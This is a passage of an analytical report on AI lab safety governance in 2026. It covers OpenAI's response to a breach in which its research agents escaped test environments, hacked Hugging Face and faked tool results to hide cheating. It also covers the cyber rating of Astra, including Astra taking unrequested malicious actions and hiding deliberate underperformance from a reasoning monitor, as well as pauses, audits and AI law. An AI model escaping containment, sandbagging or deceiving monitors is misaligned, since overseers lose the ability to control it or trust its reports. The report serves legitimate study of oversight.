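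Responders may also have lacked a quick way to stop the tests. In August, OpenAI was still developing tools that could find and halt every test of a given type across the company. The authority to stop tests is less useful if the person who has it must first search for every test that is running.

OpenAI acted fast once it understood the problem. On July 20 responders disabled 311 parts of the internal service that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and told Hugging Face about the connection. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on July 21.

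Even then the shutdown was incomplete. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped and their weights were locked down. But on July 29 they shut down one more version, which had been handling a small amount of work. OpenAI took six days to shut down this leftover version, whereas the imaginary company Calder found its forgotten test server the same evening.

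### Drift or a rare accident

OpenAI attributes the models' behavior to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks in the test appeared impossible, the models kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. The agents also exploited software flaws that nobody knew about. A company can't patch a flaw it doesn't know about, so these flaws are a fair explanation of why the isolation failed.

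The events OpenAI lists were not very unusual at the company, though. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Similar events had happened elsewhere. OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal in June, and Anthropic and Meta have said that their own models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios.

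OpenAI itself took a different view in its first statement about the breach, on July 21. It said it expected attacks by AI agents on company infrastructure "to become more commonplace". The remark was about AI attacks in general, so it doesn't strictly contradict the August report, but it is hard to reconcile with treating this breach as a freak event.

"Rare" may still be accurate for a single run, but the risk adds up over many runs. If one run in 100,000 starts an incident like this, a lab that carries out a million runs should expect about ten, and its chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000. OpenAI reviewed millions of runs after the incident, so the company could have been almost certain to have one eventually.

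Unknown flaws can explain the escapes, but not the 54 days between the first sighting and the stop, or the decision to restart the tests on July 7. IANS, a security research and advisory firm, takes the same view in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), citing gaps in monitoring and governance and warning signs that OpenAI missed despite the evidence.

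Procedural drift is one possible explanation for those gaps. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of their test environments before and that "we always try to patch them". Staff who repeatedly patch escapes could easily come to see them as part of the job. Teams that depended on one another also failed to share information, which is how practical drift causes accidents in Snook's account.

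Normalization of deviance fits the known facts better than drift does. Drift is a movement away from a written rule, and nobody has shown that OpenAI had a rule requiring staff to stop a test in these circumstances. The action plan suggests that it didn't. OpenAI says this kind of behavior didn't fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so staff may have followed their procedures correctly and still let the tests run, which would resemble what happened at NASA before Challenger. Normalization of deviance fits particularly well on June 27, when staff recognized what the agents were doing and let them carry on.

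Even that is partly a guess, because it depends on what the staff were thinking. Vaughan could study testimony from the people who made the decisions, but Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's report gives essentially no reasoning by its employees. A few sentences from the person on call on June 27 would help. "We see this every week" would support normalization, while "I thought someone else had dealt with it" would suggest a breakdown between teams. "We couldn't delay the tests" would make the emails in the *Times* look like part of a wider pattern of commercial pressure.

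### The action plan and what followed

OpenAI's plan matches the failures of June and July fairly closely. Severity triggers would give on-call staff a rule for handling alerts like the one on June 27. Naming the teams that must respond should make leaders less likely to handle an incident without hearing what others already know. Rules on who can approve a restart address the decision of July 7. OpenAI also now requires its reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

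The plan is still slow compared with the agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and the 30-minute rule starts only after that notification, so the two steps can take an hour. That is much faster than five and a half hours, but more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove the delay but leave nobody to catch a false alarm.

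Much of the plan was unfinished when OpenAI announced it. The company said it was "developing" the severity triggers and that it "will identify" the teams, so most of these remedies were not yet in place in August. OpenAI had made some real sacrifices by then, including a pause in training, but a clearer response plan is easy to promise and hard for outsiders to check.

According to 凤凰网, OpenAI disclosed that the new protections had failed in September to stop its newest model from reaching the internet, and that a later review had found earlier cases of unauthorized access that nobody had noticed. After containment failed again, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and began a full review of their behavior. This was a much firmer response than in June, but by then the public and several state attorneys general were watching.

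Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact at the company. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR or the incident. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR.

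Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't publish, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni have an obvious interest in defending themselves. But the effect on other employees doesn't depend only on the true reason. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three told OpenAI's oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak". OpenAI's new escalation rules cover problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors flag, and the rules can't work if employees keep what they notice to themselves.

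## When a model proved stronger than expected

On August 6, 2026, while OpenAI was still repairing the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face breach, it concluded from tests that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Responders had linked the breach to OpenAI's own agents 17 days earlier, but Astra had played no part in it. This time OpenAI had to decide how much to give up because of what a model might be able to do, although nothing had gone wrong.

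### What OpenAI stopped, and why

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its new models would probably reach the High level of cybersecurity risk, one below Critical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The surprise was that Astra might have reached Critical, the top level, only six months later.

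OpenAI announced the finding the next day and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. These included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Work that met the controls could continue. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

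OpenAI paused several kinds of work that summer. On August 18, it said the pauses were a response to both the breach and the Astra finding. Its September 1 post separates the two reasons more clearly.

| What OpenAI stopped | Main reason | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models running in research clusters with certain code or internet tools | The breach | Case by case, some of it fairly quickly |
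| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The breach | After two weeks |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new controls | The Astra finding | As each task met the controls; many were still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both, plus a demand for better evidence of alignment | August 28 |

The held-back large runs were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released Astra itself on September 3, 27 days after announcing the finding.

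### The evidence for a Critical rating

On September 1, OpenAI went beyond "cannot rule out" and rated Astra its first Critical model. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws in a browser component, but it had probably learned about some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one from memory.

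OpenAI's security experts learned more by giving Astra real, widely used software and a goal. They supervised the tests but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Using up to 64 subagents, Astra broke out of a browser's protections in 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

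Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI repeated the attack under harder conditions and accepted the result, although it could have used the earlier results to avoid the Critical rating. It could have ended the test with the version that had missing defenses. One criterion also requires working attacks on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. The decision step worked better than in June, when staff saw agents misbehaving and let the tests run.

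However, the framework's strictest rule, the halt on developing a Critical model, was never clearly tested. From August 7 to September 1, OpenAI said only that Astra might be Critical. When it confirmed the rating, it said in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release, and it had restarted the large training run four days earlier. The partial pause probably had much the same effect as a formal halt, but nobody outside OpenAI could see what standard the company would have had to meet to end a formal halt.

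### Why OpenAI judged the release safe

OpenAI had to protect against both people using Astra for attacks and Astra carrying out attacks that nobody had requested. Its defenses against misuse are easier to assess. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That isn't enough by itself, because if each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915^5). OpenAI therefore added filters that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and it reviews suspicious accounts.

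OpenAI also restricted who could use the most dangerous abilities. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack with ordinary access, and 92% with access through Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's program for vetted defenders. Four outside companies tried to get past the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. These are good results, though they depend on the vetting and on how long the companies had to try.

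The evidence on unrequested attacks is weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in cyber simulations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside its task, such as trying to insert harmful code into someone else's software. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in only 2 of 500 runs. A clear prohibition evidently helps a great deal, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face used routes that nobody had thought to prohibit in such detail.

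OpenAI added a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor runs while Astra works, so harm can occur before it steps in. For some requests from outside software, it can raise an alert but can't automatically stop the work. Astra is also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When OpenAI told the models to fail test questions on purpose and hide this, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but less than 11% of Astra's.

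Astra was instructed to do this, and OpenAI has not reported it doing so without instruction. But the result affects the other ratings in the system card. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement partly because it scored below certain thresholds. One of these was on a test of debugging real research experiments, where Astra solved 78%. OpenAI already treated test scores as lower bounds on ability. Now it also says that if Astra tried to underperform secretly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably."

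OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the safeguards as sufficient, and the company's leadership agreed. They relied on an internal report, of which only a summary is public. In under four weeks, OpenAI identified the danger, developed safeguards for a level its framework had never defined in detail, and decided they were sufficient. That speed could reflect months of earlier work on the same defenses, or the launch date may have influenced how much safety counted as sufficient. The summary doesn't contain enough information to tell.

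### Earlier precautions at Anthropic

Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. Anthropic reported that in one trial, people using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on their plans for acquiring a biological weapon as people using only the internet. The safeguards included filters that checked conversations for weapons-related requests and limits on how quickly data could leave the systems that held the model's weights.

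This was a sensible precaution, and Anthropic took it before any known misuse. But the safeguards were already in place when Opus 4 went on general sale, and there is no public sign that Anthropic delayed the launch for them. They required engineering work and computing power, and they wrongly blocked some questions. Anthropic had also narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch. The case therefore shows that a company will activate safeguards it has nearly finished building, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if they were a year from completion.

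In April 2026 Anthropic gave only a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wanted these organizations, some of which maintain important software, to repair flaws before attackers found them. This was a stricter limit than OpenAI placed on Astra, which anyone could use with its most dangerous abilities restricted.

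No threshold in Anthropic's framework required the restriction, because its thresholds don't cover cyberattacks by the model's users. The company noticed the danger and acted anyway, which counts in favor of its judgment. But less cautious leaders could have released the same model without breaking a capability rule, which is a weakness in the framework as a safeguard. OpenAI's framework did cover the danger, so outsiders could at least ask in August whether the company was following it.

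### Does "cannot rule out" settle ambiguous tests?

Acting on doubt means that the people who want to proceed must show that a model is below the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof that Robert Lund faced before the Challenger launch, so an ambiguous result leads to more protection instead of less. OpenAI could therefore impose controls on Astra almost four weeks before it had enough evidence for a firm rating.

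Nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability, so someone has to decide how much doubt justifies restricting a model. Suppose two companies both think there is a 15% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One restricts models when the chance is above 10%, and the other when it is above 20%. Only the first will restrict this model, though both can honestly say they act when they "cannot rule out" danger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its cutoff, and business pressure can affect where a company sets it, just as it can affect how the company interprets a test.

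Anthropic's record suggests that companies may be more willing to act on doubts about a model's capabilities when they already have the necessary safeguards. Anthropic acted on such doubts about Opus 4, for which safeguards were ready. Nine months later, it judged Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold for AI research despite admitting doubts. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a difficult case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. The two cases involved different dangers and different evidence, so both decisions may have been right.

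A precaution also becomes less useful when the tests that trigger it are too easy. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution because it passed three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may no longer distinguish between strong models. If nearly every new model triggers the precaution, it no longer helps identify the dangerous ones. The main decision is then whether the safeguards are strong enough, and OpenAI has no numerical standard for that either. Acting on doubt is still better than waiting for proof, but it moves much of the ambiguity from the capability test to the judgment about safeguards.

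### A six-week delay without a new finding

In November 2026, Anthropic began its latest pause, delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

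Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The aim is to slow a cycle in which AI systems help build better ones, which speed up the work further. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

No rule forced Anthropic to delay. It had just reported that it met its threshold for automated research, but its firm duties to delay at that threshold apply only in unusual competitive conditions. The delay is therefore evidence about what Anthropic's leaders are willing to do, but it can't show whether they would keep a rule they wanted to escape, because they chose its timing and length.

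### How much the pauses cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that measure, since a six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

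The delay gives the rest of the world much less extra time to prepare than its length suggests. In its response to Amodei's plan, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). On that estimate, each week of delay gains at most half a day. A likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the company can keep finding improvements to use when pretraining starts.

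The estimate comes from a model of how AI research will speed up, which nobody can yet check against events, so the precise number deserves little weight. But the gap between 42 days and 3 is so wide that a large gap would remain even if the estimate were quite wrong. A pause can be a real commercial sacrifice and still provide almost no extra time for safety work outside the company.

The waiting period may have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when AI would become far more capable than people. A 14-day wait postponed that point by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait recurs with each new model. But the effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These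 figures can't be compared directly with the estimate of two to three days, which uses a different measure and concerns an earlier level of danger.

Critics wanted a much bigger slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. A 14-day wait can be far too short to make the risk very small and still show whether Anthropic keeps a promise that slows its own research.

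Investors didn't seem to think the announcement would hurt Anthropic much. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. This is weak evidence, because the stock was already volatile and Amodei proposed new laws for the whole industry in the same essay. However, Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If the transfers last, they could set Anthropic back more than the delay.

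Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decision. Mythos Preview and the pretraining delay support Amodei's claim, while Anthropic's dropping of its pause commitment in February supports Mowshowitz's.

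OpenAI's pause was a moderately demanding test. The company kept its largest run on hold until August 28 and accepted that its new monitoring would use computing power. That use continues after the pause ends, which makes it a better sign of commitment than a pause of a few weeks. But OpenAI has not said when it originally meant to release Astra, so outsiders can't calculate how long the finding delayed it. The release still came early enough for OpenAI to hope to overtake Anthropic, and the company never faced the harder choice of keeping a finished model off the market for six months while a rival sold one.

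A company would lose less by pausing if its rivals had to pause too. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), a proposal from GovAI, described a scheme in which a developer would pause certain work if its model failed a dangerous-capability test. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work, and they would all resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. OpenAI's framework bound only OpenAI, so when it announced its finding about Astra, other companies were free to use the time to catch up.

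### Whether the pause depended on the breach

The two-week training pause would almost certainly not have happened that summer without the breach. OpenAI says it paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. It hasn't given the exact dates, but if the pause began when responders traced the breach on July 20, it was over by August 3, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra.

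OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra in some way anyway after finding that it could break into a hardened browser, because its framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. The company had also prepared early for a threshold in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts as its models neared the High level in biology.

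How strict the response would have been is much less certain. Before the breach, executives had reportedly cited release dates when employees raised concerns about monitoring. If leaders still thought that way, they might have waited for firmer proof that Astra was Critical, or decided that two pieces of software weren't "many." But after July, another escape would have been far more damaging to the company.

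The breach also made it easier to respond to the finding, because OpenAI had already begun isolating its research systems and expanding its monitors and could apply that work to Astra. Without that work, the company would have had to choose between a longer delay and weaker protection. That choice would have tested the framework better.

OpenAI says it is preparing for a model that reaches the Critical level in biology, which includes being able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. It is working through four possible scenarios and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. Astra scored below the Critical thresholds on all four current tests, though OpenAI says those thresholds are preliminary. If OpenAI publishes the required safeguards before a model comes close to the Critical level, outsiders will be able to check whether the company keeps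 to them when a launch is pending.

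## What outside inspection, audit and law change

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its published rules only if they have truthful information about what it does. Until recently, AI companies supplied nearly all of that information themselves. Six have now agreed to hire outside auditors, and economists have tested how well that arrangement works in another industry.

### Auditors who depended on the plants they checked

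In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, set up yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured the pollution. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

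Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or roughly $200. Taking the samples and having a laboratory analyze them would usually have cost more than that, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region, which then had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor got a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. A separate technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year an auditor's pay depended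 partly on how closely their readings matched the agency's.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, which lowers the rate to about 6%.

A pass is better evidence that a plant meets the limit when there are fewer false passes. Suppose 50 of 100 plants meet the limit and all 50 pass. If 29 of the other 50 also pass, 63% of the 79 passes are correct, but if only 6 do, 89% of 56 are.

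Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully about the plants that no longer chose or paid them. This is the most useful finding for AI companies, because it means that choosing a reputable firm is not enough.

The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and it could close a plant or have its water and electricity disconnected. Truthful audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had been able to act on them.

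Duflo and her colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, since a second team can sample the same chimney two weeks later. An AI auditor's judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is harder to check, but much of the evidence behind it comes from tests, which a second evaluator could repeat on the same version of the model.

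Random rechecks work best when an auditor does many jobs. If each reading has a 20% chance of being rechecked, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of at least one recheck (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor who writes one report a year for a single AI client would face only a 20% chance. But there are so few frontier companies that rechecking every audit would be affordable.

### Inspectors whom the company didn't invite

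Government inspections avoid the conflict of interest, but they are hard to study because inspectors usually go where there has been an accident or a complaint. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoids this problem by using data from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries to inspect. The study compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but didn't get one.

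Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put companies out of business. The decline in injuries was modest, but it came from a visit that the employer had neither requested nor provoked.

The inspectors could also fine employers and order them to fix hazards. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if an employer could choose its inspector, negotiate what the inspector examines and keep the report private, as a company that hires its own auditor often can. Employers also have a financial reason to prevent injuries, which raise their insurance costs. A lab would bear a much smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may need stronger outside pressure than those employers do.

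Researchers couldn't easily repeat the California study with AI labs, because there are too few labs and catastrophes are too rare. They could instead count smaller events, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, but only if labs were required to record them in the same way.

### California makes a company's own rules binding

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own published rules can therefore be breaking California law.

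OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose in May 2026. The company committed to assess each new model in four areas (cyberattacks, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign it one of three risk tiers in each. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accuses OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI published no tiers for the June preview of GPT-5.6, its full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

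OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and that it shares its findings through system cards and its frameworks. It assessed all three models under its older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face breach had just made prominent. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but they don't appear in the published system cards. On the facts reported so far, the accusation looks strong regarding what OpenAI wrote, but weaker as evidence that the company neglected the risk, since Astra's system card covers a good deal of testing for unrequested attacks.

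A nonprofit's accusation is not a legal finding. Only the state's attorney general can sue to enforce this law, and there is no public sign of a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost at most $3 million. OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and $3 million is about 0.0002% of that. In terms of the earlier example of the invented lab, the fine adds almost nothing to the loss from breaking a promise. A lawsuit could still hurt the company by forcing it to hand over documents.

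The law also gives companies a reason to make vague promises because, as Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston points out, they choose the rules that they must then obey. Anyone can see when a company breaks a promise to give every model a risk tier in four areas, but a promise to "consider relevant risks" is hard to break. SB 53 also allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons within 30 days, so the imaginary company Calder could have rewritten its threshold legally. The law therefore helps commitments persist mainly when a company forgets or ignores a rule it hasn't changed.

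### Reporting incidents to a government

SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the Hugging Face breach isn't known to have done. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's agents faked tool results to hide cheating, and lawyers could dispute whether that qualifies.

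Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a small part, was already on the European market at the time, regulators could argue that its involvement triggered the duty. But a reporting rule shouldn't depend on which of the two models was more involved.

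Extending the duty to internal models would improve safety more than shortening the deadline would. A lab's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released yet, and the lab often tests it with fewer safeguards.

Europe has stronger powers over models on its market. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, demand access to it, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. No American arrangement described here gives a safety regulator all of these powers.

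American officials have mostly reacted after the event. Besides Alabama's subpoena, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that plaintiffs in a class action accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no excuse. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. Such records would be more useful than a company's summary, though someone would have to remove passwords and attack methods first.

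### The White House accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short agreement. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement describes four layers of protection. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

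The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only a start. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

In October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord gives the task force no way to punish a company that doesn't report an incident.

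The September text contained no dates. On December 3 the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
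| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old arrangement, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The auditor must be in place a month before the minimum standards are due. That could be useful if the auditor only watches the company write them. But if the auditor helps write the standards and then assesses the company against them, it will be checking its own work.

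Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises this conflict among others, objecting that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. An evaluator could agree to examine only a few controls, find them satisfactory and issue a favorable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that list what the auditor didn't examine. Another commercial auditor, writing in Federal News Network (*I audit tech companies for a living*, 2026), asks for rules that would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

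Both writers earn a living from this kind of work and would benefit from rules that favor established firms. Their warning about price is still sound, because in Gujarat the going rate had fallen below the cost of an honest audit. Their remedies are less convincing. Gujarat already had qualifications, certification and limits on how long a firm could keep a client, and nearly three in ten audits were still false passes. Disclosure and accreditation would also leave the client free to drop the auditor the next year.

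The six companies could instead pay into a common fund, and a separate body could assign the auditors, set their fees and arrange the rechecks. Trump's proposed board might do this if it is created. The companies are rich enough that the money would hardly matter, so a refusal would suggest that they object to something other than the cost.

### Who controls each arrangement

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a June 2026 executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the federal government access to models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy calls the framework "secretive" in her title, and that secrecy makes it hard to judge what officials do with the access.

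| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider | Who pays | What access the outsider gets | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Nobody; the law requires no auditor | Not applicable | Published frameworks and reports to the state | Nobody under this law; the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, if it wants an evaluation | The Commission | Documents and the model itself | The Commission, for models on the EU market |
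| White House accord | The company | The company | Not specified | The company |
| June executive order | The federal government | Not public | Models up to 30 days before release | Nobody under the framework |
| METR and Redwood's investigation of OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with the two nonprofits | The investigators took no payment | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site | OpenAI |

The US government can also use export controls to stop a release. In June, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw two models. This power comes from trade law, and nobody has published a rule for what level of danger would lead the department to use it. A company can't prepare for an unpublished standard, and officials could use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

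### Six days at OpenAI

After the July breach, METR called for independent researchers to lead investigations of serious AI incidents, or at least to review them in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought investigators would need enough access to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

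METR and Redwood got something closer to the narrower kind. The investigators had six days on site within a capped period, and some of the data came late. On a visit that short, a two-day delay uses up a third of the time. They also couldn't examine why staff had let the tests continue.

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting the investigators in. No law required it, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. They took no payment, which avoided one of the two problems with Gujarat's old arrangement but not the other, because OpenAI still decided who could come, how long they could stay and which questions they could ask. An investigator who pushes too hard may not be invited back. Anthropic had similar control over METR's August review through a veto, which it did not use.

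Repeated access seems to achieve more than a single visit. METR reported in October that it had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

### Do outsiders know enough?

Trump told reporters that it is very hard for an outsider to get into these models because they are so complex. Desai argues more narrowly that people who test models and professional auditors cannot automatically do each other's jobs. Testers understand how models behave and how attackers use them, while auditors know how to examine management, controls and evidence.

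The record suggests that outsiders can contribute. In May 2026, METR published its Frontier Risk Report after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it their most capable internal models and a lot of private information. It describes 44 cases of agents knowingly doing something their users didn't want, which sometimes meant escaping a test environment or hiding what they had done. METR also found the mistake in Anthropic's staff survey, which took care rather than inside knowledge.

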